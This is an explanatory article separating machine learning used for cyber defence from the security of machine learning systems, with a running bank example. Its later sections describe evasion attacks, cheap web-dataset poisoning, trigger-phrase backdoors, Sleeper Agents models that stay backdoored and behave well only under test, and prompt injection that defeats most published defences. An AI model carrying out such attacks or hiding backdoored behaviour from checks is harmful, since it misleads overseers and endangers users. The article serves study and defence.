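# Using machine learning for security versus securing machine learning systems

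## The two meanings of "AI and cybersecurity"

"AI and cybersecurity" covers two kinds of research. Machine learning for security uses a learned model to defend software, networks or people. Securing machine learning protects a model, its data and the systems that build and run it. Many people call both "AI security", so listeners often cannot tell which one a speaker means.

Suppose a bank runs two AI systems. One is a phishing filter, which has learned from past email to spot messages that try to trick employees into giving up passwords or paying false invoices. The other is a customer assistant on the bank's website. It uses a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce fluent answers. The assistant is connected to the bank's own systems so that it can look up balances and order replacement cards. After a bad quarter for fraud, the board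 sets aside money and tells the head of technology to "improve our AI security".

If the board wants a better filter, the job belongs to the email security team and a data scientist or two. They retrain the filter on recent phishing messages, then test it on mail it has not processed before to measure how much phishing it catches and how much legitimate mail it blocks. This work does not make the assistant any harder to trick. Most of the money goes on labelled email, computing and analysts' hours.

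Or perhaps the board has read about chatbots leaking customer data and wants a better protected assistant. That is work for the engineers who built it and for whoever decides which accounts and tools it can reach. They need red teaming, which the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *AI Threat Glossary* defines as structured attempts to break or abuse an AI system, for instance by extracting data from it or by prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the model reads, so that it follows the attacker instead of its user). A labelled archive of old email would not help them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, divides responsibility for securing such assistants among the model's developers, the companies that deploy it, the providers of tools and outside services, and the users. The result therefore depends partly on people the bank does not employ, and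 some of this budget goes on supplier contracts.

Banks have trouble with the vocabulary too. According to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*, the US Treasury and its industry partners compiled an optional lexicon of AI terms for them so that lawyers, engineers and business managers would mean the same thing by the same word.

### Models, pipelines and agents

In this field, a model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Training produces that behaviour. For the phishing filter, developers supply thousands of emails that people have already labelled "phishing" or "fine", and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until the model's verdicts match the labels as closely as possible. A simple filter may have a few hundred weights, and a large language model has billions. A thief who copies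 the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda from the research institute RAND, the security company Irregular and several other organisations, value the research behind the weights of leading models in billions of dollars and call the weights priority targets for foreign intelligence services.

A model does very little without the software around it. *Exploiting AI for Attacks* (Schröer, Pajola and colleagues, 2025) points out that ChatGPT, which most people think of as a language model, is a software system that combines a language model with input processing, safety checks and output formatting. The bank's filter is a smaller system of the same kind, in which the model produces a score and ordinary mail software acts on it. This matters for security because the surrounding software has ordinary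 bugs, and an attacker who finds one may not need to attack the model at all.

The AI pipeline is broader still and includes everything used to produce and serve a model, such as data, code, hardware, suppliers and staff access. Stealing a password from an engineer at the company that trained the bank's language model is an attack on the pipeline, even though it involves no machine learning.

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or reading mail, over many steps. An assistant that only answers questions about opening hours is not an agent, but the bank's assistant became one when the bank let it check an account, order a card and confirm the order by email. A successful trick can now harm a customer more than a wrong answer would.

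### Attackers and what they can damage

An attacker is anyone who deliberately works against a system, such as a fraudster, a foreign intelligence service or a bank's own employee. Security differs from ordinary reliability mainly because attackers adapt. A filter that misses 2% of phishing messages in a test will miss more once criminals learn which ones get through.

Defenders cannot prepare for every attacker, so they write a threat model, which states which attackers they plan for and what those attackers want, know and can do. "Model" here does not mean a machine learning model. The attack surface is the set of places where an attacker can interact with the system. For the filter, that is incoming mail, plus any "report phishing" button whose clicks feed the next round of training. For the assistant, it is the chat box, every document the assistant reads and every tool it can call.

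Damage can be classified by which of three properties it affects. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, integrity means that nobody can alter data or behaviour without permission, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. These properties were in use long before the current interest in AI. *Data Mining Approaches for Intrusion Detection* (Lee and Stolfo, 1998) adopts an earlier definition of an intrusion as an attempt to compromise any of the three. They also apply fairly easily to models. Schröer and colleagues list the copying of a model through repeated queries under confidentiality, and a detector's misclassification of malware under integrity. For availability, they cite MathGPT, a service that an attacker could stall with an infinite loop in Python.

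An attack on availability can disable a model that is used for security. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) observed in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that an attacker can, without getting anything past a filter, make it reject so much legitimate traffic that the administrators switch it off.

### One label, several meanings

The term "AI security" is ambiguous. In *What is AI security?*, on IBM's website, Badman and Kosinski define it as "the process of using AI to enhance an organization's security posture". This is machine learning for security, and phishing detection is one of their examples. They acknowledge that the term has other definitions, including securing AI deployments, for which they discuss red teaming, so the page covers both of the bank's projects under the same name.

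The two meanings are easy to confuse. Badman and Kosinski write that organisations without AI security face an average cost of $5.36 million per data breach, against a global average of $4.45 million in 2023. Here "AI security" means defensive tools that use AI. A manager at the bank who took it to mean protection for AI systems might put the figure in a budget request for the customer assistant, where it is irrelevant.

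Gekker and colleagues report the opposite usage, in which the phrase refers to "protecting AI systems from cyber threats". They also report a third, in which it refers to the consequences of advanced AI for national security. A prominent example of the third usage came on 14 February 2025, when the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government's announcement, explained that the name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Although cyber-attacks were only one of these examples, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* took "security" to mean cybersecurity and reported that the institute would now devote itself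 to countering AI cyber threats.

Gekker and colleagues think the phrase came to cover so much because the technology changed. In their account, early work in the field dealt with inputs that fool classifiers and tampering with training data, because models were then small parts of larger systems. As general-purpose language models spread, from GPT-3 in 2020 onwards, the phrase expanded to include the theft of weights, whether a model makes cyberattacks easier, the use of AI in defensive tools, and the containment of agents that might turn malicious. Gekker and colleagues adopt this broad definition, which suits an agenda for a whole field but would not help the bank's head of technology decide whom to hire. The experts they consulted seem to have noticed the problem, since they ranked a standard taxonomy of terms ninth among the most cost-effective priorities.

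In a World Economic Forum survey cited in the same agenda, 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly in the coming year, but only 37% had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them. It matters to keep the two meanings apart because an organisation can be alert to how AI will change attacks and defences, and still connect a chatbot to its customer accounts without assessing the chatbot's security.

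Attackers also use models, to write phishing messages or look for software flaws. An older article from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, grouped this with the security of AI systems and the use of AI in defence. Schröer and colleagues call it offensive AI, meaning the deliberate use of a model to attack any target, including another model. They complain that academics and journalists confuse it with adversarial AI, which they define as attacks that exploit a model's weaknesses. Offensive AI is a reason to work on both using machine learning for security and securing machine learning systems, since defenders have to protect both ordinary networks and models from it.

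### Where the two directions began

Machine learning for security is the older of the two as an organised effort, and junk mail was one of its first subjects. In the late 1990s commercial mail programs let users write their own filtering rules. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, objected that most users could not write good rules and that junk mail kept changing anyway. They had a program learn from mail that people had already sorted. It reduced each message to 500 features, such as whether a given word appeared, whether the text contained "FREE!" and what kind of address the sender had. From the sorted mail it estimated how often each feature turned up in junk and in legitimate messages, and then combined the estimates by Bayes' rule:

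P(junk | message) ∝ P(junk) × P(feature 1 | junk) × … × P(feature 500 | junk)

The filter computes the same product for legitimate mail and compares the two. Multiplying assumes that the features occur independently within each class of mail. This is plainly false for words in a sentence, and Sahami and colleagues had limited trust in the resulting probabilities. They also thought losing a good message was much worse than letting a bad one in. So the filter blocked a message only when the computed probability of junk exceeded 99.9%, which is the right threshold if losing a good message is 999 times as bad as admitting a bad one.

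They trained the filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 later ones. Using only words as features, it caught 94.3% of the junk, and 97.1% of the messages it blocked were junk. When they added the hand-picked features, it caught 98.3% and blocked no legitimate mail. The test was small, and the percentages imply it included only 76 legitimate messages. But the method worked on the mail of the time, and nobody had to maintain the rules by hand.

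Lee and Stolfo made a similar complaint about intrusion detection, the monitoring of computers and networks for signs of a break-in. Existing systems matched activity against attack patterns that experts had coded by hand, so they missed attacks that nobody had coded. Lee and Stolfo used recordings of the requests that sendmail, a widely used mail server program, made to the operating system. They applied a rule-learning program to these recordings to find rules that distinguished normal sequences of requests from abnormal ones. Their best version classified about 1% of the segments in unseen normal recordings as abnormal, compared with at least 4.4% in every recording of an attack, including kinds of attack absent from the training data. Rules that described known attacks instead of normal behaviour did much worse on new attacks.

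Schröer and colleagues date the beginnings of learned intrusion detection to 1999. This is slightly late, because Lee and Stolfo presented this work at a conference in 1998. Lee and Stolfo also cite a 1992 system that kept statistical profiles of users' normal behaviour. The late 1990s are a fair date for the start of the direction as a whole, though some of its ideas are older.

Work on securing machine learning grew out of the success of security tools that use it. If a filter learns from the traffic it receives, the people who send that traffic can influence what it learns. "Can Machine Learning Be Secure?", a 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley, raised this concern and used an intrusion detector as its running example. It defined an "attack" as targeting the learning system and an "intrusion" as targeting the computer that the system guards. The paper needed this distinction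 because the two had become easy to confuse, as someone might attack the detector in order to intrude on the network later.

Earlier work had considered attacks on learning systems. In 1993, Kearns and Li proved that a learner required to keep its error rate below ε can in general tolerate an attacker only if the attacker controls less than ε/(1+ε) of the training examples. For an error rate of 10%, that limit is about 9%. In 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming described training a second spam filter on the responses of a first one, to find words that would get spam past the first.

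Barreno and colleagues added a general framework and a calculation of how much effort an attacker needs to corrupt a learner. They imagined a simple detector that treats anything within a fixed radius of the average of past data as normal, and keeps retraining on whatever it accepts. If the detector starts with N genuine data points, an attacker must plant at least N(e^D − 1) more to move the average by D radii. With 1,000 genuine points and a distance of three radii, that comes to about 19,000 planted points. The researchers acknowledged that no serious product worked like this, and called their proposed defences speculative.

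*Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, grew out of a 2010 talk and described an emerging field that by then had its own name. The same year, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues followed up the original paper and used their framework to guide attacks on SpamBayes, a popular statistical spam filter.

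## Machine learning as a tool for defending software and networks

Defenders use machine learning mainly to detect attacks and malicious files, to find and repair flaws in code, and to triage warnings, which means deciding which to deal with first and what to do about them. It does some of these jobs much better than others, mostly because some answers take far less effort to check.

### Detecting attacks and malicious files

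A detector takes in a record of an event, such as a download, a login or a connection between two computers. Software turns the record into features, such as the size of a file, the operating system functions it calls or the hour of the login. The model turns the features into a score, and any score above a threshold raises an alarm. A classifier, such as the bank's phishing filter, learns the scoring from labelled examples and works best on attacks that resemble them. An anomaly detector learns what normal activity is like and flags departures from it. It can catch a new kind of attack, but it will also flag harmless activity that is unusual, such as an accountant logging in at midnight from a hotel.

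Both kinds have trouble because attacks are rare. Suppose the bank's network produces 1,000,000 events a day and 100 of them are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones. It raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

The share of alarms that are real is called precision, and the general formula is:

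precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the base rate, the share of all events that are malicious. The detector catches a share d of the malicious events and flags a share f of the harmless ones. With p = 0.0001, d = 0.99 and f = 0.01, precision is 0.98%. Catching every attack would raise it only to 0.99%. The false alarm rate, f, affects precision far more. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless event in 10,000, instead of one in 100.

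If an analyst needs ten minutes per alarm, one day's alarms take 1,683 hours to review, which would require about 210 people working eight-hour shifts. No bank will pay for that many analysts, so staff either raise the threshold and miss more attacks or stop reading the alarms.

Judging a detector requires knowing how rare its target is as well as its error rates, as Stefan Axelsson pointed out about intrusion detection in 1999. Rarity is much less of a problem for junk mail filters because junk is so common. About 70% of the messages in Sahami and colleagues' test were junk, and at that base rate the same detector would have a precision of 99.6%.

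The bank could pass the alarms through a second detector. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 98 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain, which is a manageable number to review in a day. But detectors that learn from similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so the real gain is smaller.

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few organisations ran anomaly detectors on their networks after years of promising academic results. They argued that learning algorithms are better at recognising things similar to their training data than at finding something new, which an anomaly detector has to do. Ordinary traffic also varies so much that most unusual activity is harmless. Mistakes do more harm than in product recommendation, for example, where a bad suggestion barely affects the shop. When an alarm shows only that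 activity is unusual, the analyst has to work out whether it is an attack, a difficulty they called the semantic gap. Researchers had few good ways to test their detectors, because companies rarely share real traffic, and many papers still relied on simulated traffic from 1998 and 1999. Sommer and Paxson encouraged researchers to continue, but advised them to aim at a specific kind of attack and to explain why a detector works.

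Daniel Arp and colleagues (2022) found that basic errors were widespread in research on machine learning for security. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, they listed ten pitfalls, including ignoring the base rate, and checked 30 papers from leading security conferences. Every paper had at least three. A common mistake is to use unrepresentative data. If the harmless Android apps in a dataset come from Google's store and the malicious ones come mostly from elsewhere, a model can score well by learning which store an app came from. Another mistake is data snooping, in which a model learns from information that nobody would have had at the time, such as malware newer than the samples in the test. Arp and colleagues also re-examined a published network detector and found that a simple statistical rule did at least as well as its neural networks.

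Researchers can fix some of this. In *TESSERACT* (2019), Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues tested Android malware detectors only on apps newer than the training data, with a realistic share of malware. Results that had looked excellent in earlier papers got much worse. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), Guo, Potter and colleagues cite large models built for network traffic and program code that outperform older machine learning at threat detection. Language models can also narrow the semantic gap by explaining why an event looks suspicious. But none of this changes the base rate. A better model helps the bank only if it lowers the false alarm rate on the bank's own network, which a benchmark score does not measure.

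### Finding and patching flaws in code

A model that reads source code also raises false alarms, but they are much easier to remove than false alarms about suspicious logins, because a program can often prove that a flaw in code exists. No program can prove that a midnight login came from an intruder.

Suppose an image-processing library reads an image's width from the file and sets aside memory to match, without checking that the rest of the file fits. If the file gives too small a width, the library writes past the end of that memory. An attacker who chooses the bytes carefully may then be able to run their own program on the victim's computer.

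There are two common ways to search for such a flaw. A fuzzer runs the library on huge numbers of slightly altered files and watches for crashes. A language model reads the code, picks out suspicious places and writes short scripts that build files to reach them. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of seven systems from a 2025 competition, found that most teams combined the two. Even the model's failed attempts were useful, because a fuzzer could keep altering a file that had almost worked until it did.

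To confirm the flaw, the system runs the library on the suspect file with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program at the first illegal use of memory and reports where it happened. If the crash repeats, the flaw is real. The system then groups crashes that have the same cause, because one flaw can produce many crashing files. One team's system produced more than 1,200 crashing files for a single flaw before it ran out of resources.

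To write the patch, a language model uses the crash report and the surrounding code to find the cause, then changes the code, in this case by adding a check that the image fits. The system rebuilds the library, tests it on the file that caused the crash and runs the project's own tests. If anything fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

This final check is the weak point, because a patch can stop the crash without fixing the flaw. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI coding agents a set of flaws and the inputs that triggered them, then had people review every patch that passed the automatic checks. The reviewers rejected 20 of 53 patches from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches stopped an endless loop by arbitrarily limiting the number of iterations. Another fixed a crash in an image library but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours, an error the library's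 tests did not cover.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge with the health research agency ARPA-H from 2023 to 2025. The competition began with 42 teams, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 in credits for language models.

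The organisers took real open-source programs, such as curl, which transfers data over networks, and planted 63 flaws in them. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on past ones, so that a language model could not reproduce an answer from its training data. Teams earned up to two points for proving a flaw existed and up to six for patching it, but last-minute submissions earned half as many. Inaccurate submissions reduced a team's score.

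According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. Patches took 45 minutes on average. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won $4 million for first place. The security company Trail of Bits won $3 million for second, and Theori won $1.5 million for third.

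DARPA gives the average cost as about $152 per task and compares it with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is too generous because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including a proof without a patch or a verdict on someone else's report. The same slides put total spending at $359,000, which comes to about $8,300 for each of the 43 flaws patched. A single team would probably pay less per flaw, since all seven teams were looking for the same ones.

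Zhang and colleagues show that the scores partly reflected how well the systems were engineered. An ordinary fuzzer, under good laboratory conditions, could find 34 of the 63 flaws, and each of the two basic coding agents could patch about half. A system that had applied such techniques reliably for the whole 143 hours would have finished in the top three. Team Atlanta won by a wide margin largely because its system kept running after its closest rivals' systems had stopped. Still, the finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit language models for most of these finds. Some of these flaws appeared only with inputs that random changes to a file almost never produce, such as a valid PDF containing a particular kind of form.

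The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12. DARPA then offered bonus prizes for work on important open-source software, and by March 2026 the teams had found another 83 flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

### Project Glasswing

The number of software flaws found with machine learning grew sharply in 2026. In April the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model not released to the public, so that they could search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also ran the model on open-source software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by late May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser,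 over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

In October Anthropic raised the count to at least 129,000 verified flaws for April to July, plus 5,500 from its own open-source work up to October. More than 33,000 of them had so far been rated high or critical, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). These figures are based partly on a survey of some partners. Outsiders cannot check them, because companies often repair their own products without publishing the details.

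The open-source part is easier to follow. Anthropic keeps a public dashboard, and Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied its May figures to a security mailing list. They can be set beside the figures that Anthropic (2026) gave for November:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
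| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the November candidates and judged 94.2% of them to be real flaws. That is far better than the 1% in the detection example, and it supports the idea that flaws in code are easier to check than alarms. But the firms had reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, starting with those that seemed serious. The 94.2% also includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, although it lags behind.

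The security writer Bruce Schneier criticized the May update in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complaining that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was withholding the details. He also rejected the idea that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) was similarly critical in its headline and counted only 217 fixes.

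The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, got that number by counting entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The dashboard's 629 also includes flaws that maintainers repaired without replying to the report. So 629 is the better count of repairs, but it is still small next to 37,966 candidates.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined whether Mythos itself was a leap. The review distinguished finding a flaw from writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the owner never allowed. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, on an index built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing.

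Epoch AI thought the evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of published flaws of high or critical severity was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, spending on the search had also jumped, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic alone, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The curl project is a useful case because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos reported five flaws there, of which only one was confirmed, with low severity. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos mainly raised fewer false alarms and ranked its findings better. Those improvements may be important because the project is short of human time to check reports.

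### Triage and response

People review both the alarms from detectors and the reports from scanners. A triage system takes these in, along with context such as logs or a list of the most important computers. It ranks them in a queue, often with a short explanation and a suggested response, such as locking an account or disconnecting a laptop. Some systems carry out the response automatically.

A machine learning system that triages security alerts and responds to them can dismiss a real attack, which gives the attacker more time. It can also act on a false alarm and cause an outage, for example by disconnecting a bank's payment server. It therefore makes sense to automate the responses that staff can easily reverse and leave the rest to people. Attackers can also target the triage model itself by planting text in the logs it reads.

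Guo and colleagues found that AI had advanced automation in security operations centres, where analysts watch for attacks, but that in 2025 few organisations used it to triage or repair software flaws. Companies are now selling AI for both. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* describes a billion-dollar programme of subsidised access and support that would let water and electricity companies, among others, use OpenAI's models to analyse suspicious activity and decide which risks are most urgent.

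There is less evidence on how well machine learning can judge whether a security report is valid. In the AI Cyber Challenge, systems had to classify 13 security reports as valid or invalid, and eight were valid. The best system that relied on a language model's judgement got 10 right and another got 9, while answering "valid" every time would have scored 8. Three other systems relied mainly on matching a report to a crashing input and never labelled a report invalid. One of them assessed seven reports and another assessed one, both without a mistake, while the third assessed eight and wrongly accepted two. Thirteen reports are too few to rank the methods.

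Severity ratings can be unreliable too. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Mythos may rank flaws better than earlier models did, as Epoch AI thinks, but when nine in ten reports are rated high or critical, maintainers still have to work out which to handle first.

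Some of the work of checking reports has moved to volunteer maintainers. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers asked for them that way. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner as not being security flaws, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. In late October, curl stopped accepting private reports of low and medium severity because so many were arriving from all sources. VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is much more convincing than its count of fixes.

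### The same search serves attackers

Security researchers call a model's ability to find software flaws dual use because it helps both attackers and defenders. A file that crashes a program can convince its maintainer that a flaw is real, but it is also a first step towards an exploit. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model, which Mozilla used to repair Firefox, showed significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, and wrote an exploit that forged website certificates. A criminal with that exploit could have set up a copy of a bank's website that looked genuine to customers. The library's developers have since fixed the flaw.

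Guo and colleagues argue that advanced AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because the two sides are in unequal positions. An attacker may need only one flaw, so a program can still be vulnerable after its developers fix 95 of its 100 flaws. Attackers can also use unreliable tools, since they lose little more than time by rerunning an exploit that fails nine times in ten. Developers, however, will soon anger their customers if four in ten of their patches are wrong. Even a correct patch protects users only once they install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw in the old version.

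Project Glasswing gives this argument some support. Finding flaws became fast, but patching a serious one still took about two weeks on average, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic agrees that the period when people find flaws quickly but fix them slowly brings new risks.

Defenders have the source code, the tests and permission to search, and they can look for flaws before they release a program. Repairing a flaw also protects against every attacker at once. Anthropic made this argument for giving defenders access to Mythos before models of similar ability became widespread. Guo and colleagues also recommend early access for defenders, and think that with coordinated effort defenders could eventually gain the advantage.

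How well defenders respond depends on who has to make the repairs. Companies that used another Anthropic tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. At about the same time, open-source maintainers had patched only 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Companies can assign paid staff immediately, whereas most open-source repairs wait for volunteers. A water company with old equipment and no security team is worse off than either, because it may be unable to install a patch that already exists.

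The head start is also temporary. Axios reports fears that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, will bring AI-enabled attacks sooner than expected. The startup AISLE says that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to advertise Mythos, although recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it. So the short-term argument looks right for slowly patched software, but much weaker for a browser whose maker can fix 271 flaws in one release.

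### What counts as success

Machine learning for security succeeds if it reduces harm to the systems it defends. For a bank, that means less stolen money, fewer leaked records and fewer hours offline. Alarms, discovered flaws and patches are easier to count, but all can rise while the harm stays the same. A detector can catch more attacks but raise so many false alarms that analysts miss the real ones. Developers can release a patch that few people install, which is why Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws does not measure how many users are safe.

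The number of flaws that attackers have exploited is hard to interpret. VulnCheck found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the CVE list, the main public catalogue of software flaws, and knew of only two that attackers had used. It took this as a sign that the flaws were not much use to attackers. But the number would also be low if defenders had repaired the dangerous flaws in time, which is the purpose of the project.

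Separating the two explanations would require comparing break-ins and losses at similar organisations with and without the tools. Neither the AI Cyber Challenge nor Project Glasswing has published such a comparison. Benchmarks do not provide this evidence either, since only one of the roughly fifteen that Epoch AI collected was specifically about defence. The closest example of prevented harm in Anthropic's May update is a single fraud case. A criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls, and a partner bank used Mythos to help detect and stop the resulting $1.5 million wire transfer.

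## Protecting models, weights and the AI pipeline

Securing machine learning covers the behaviour a model has learned, the information it reveals when people use it, and the weights and the machines that hold them. These fail in different ways, so they need different defences. For example, a sentence hidden in an email could make a bank's AI assistant send a customer's balance to a stranger. If the bank had trained the assistant on old letters from customers, it might repeat one of them. A thief who broke into the company that built the model could steal a working copy.

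### Evasion

An evasion attack changes an input so that a deployed model misjudges it. When developers train a classifier, they adjust its weights to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to increase the loss:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the original input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and y is its correct label. The model is f, the loss is L, and δ is the change the attacker makes. The limit ε keeps the change to each pixel so small that a person sees the same picture. A quick approximate solution moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

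δ = ε × sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda in a way people could not see. The classifier had labelled the original a panda with 58% confidence, but it labelled the altered version a gibbon with 99% confidence.

Their explanation was that many tiny changes add up. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results. A small colour photograph has about 150,000 pixel values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and the attacker changes each value by 0.01, each change moves the score by only 0.0001 on average, but together the changes move it by 15.

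An attacker trying to get a scam past a bank's phishing filter can't change words by tiny amounts, so they replace or rearrange them while keeping the scam convincing. They may not need the filter's weights, because inputs that fool one model often fool others trained on similar data.

The best-tested defence is adversarial training. At each step of training, developers search for the most damaging small change to each example and train the model to give the right answer anyway. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Oriented Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten categories. Ordinary classifiers get nearly all of the unaltered pictures right. Under a strong automated attack, the best adversarially trained model got 74% right. The paper predicted that more computing would raise this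 slowly to about 90%, roughly the limit for people too, since some of the altered pictures no longer resemble their original category. Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from the test, but 74% is still poor for a problem that researchers had studied for ten years.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning tampers with training data, so the model is faulty before anyone uses it. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures again. Some of the domain names in those addresses have lapsed, and whoever buys one controls what later developers download from it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the pictures in either of two popular datasets.

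One proposed defense is for publishers to add a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of each picture, to the list. A developer can then discard any picture that has changed since the list came out. This also discards pictures that a website has resized for harmless reasons, and it cannot catch material that was bad from the start.

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a model, often planted by poisoning its training data. The model behaves normally until a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, appears in its input. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach language models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This held at every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest model learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest,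 and the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

This is consistent with Kearns and Li's 1993 limit, which concerned an attacker who wants to raise a model's overall error rate. A backdoor changes very few of the model's answers, so it needs far less data and ordinary accuracy tests miss it. Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, however, and the experiment does not show whether 250 documents could plant more complicated behavior in a much larger model.

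Further training may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the real trigger, so they behaved well in tests while keeping the backdoor.

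MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers (*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, 2024). Given one case with the backdoor active and one with it inactive, their probes ranked the two correctly more than 99% of the time. But the researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, and an attacker's might leave fainter traces. A probe that monitors millions of conversations for a very rare trigger also has the same base rate problem as the bank's intrusion detector.

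### Prompt injection

The bank's assistant receives the bank's instructions, the customer's question and the text of any document it opens as one sequence of words. Nothing in that sequence reliably separates instructions from material to read. If a customer asks for a summary of a letter that contains a hidden instruction to forward the account history, the assistant may follow it. Programmers largely solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no equivalent separation.

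Many proposed defences train the model to ignore injected instructions or use a second model to detect them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the earlier tests had mainly used fixed lists of old attacks. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

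A better approach is to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and to limit the harm that follows. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that uses two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads the untrusted documents but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks that information against fixed rules before every action. An instruction hidden in a document therefore cannot add a step to the plan. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

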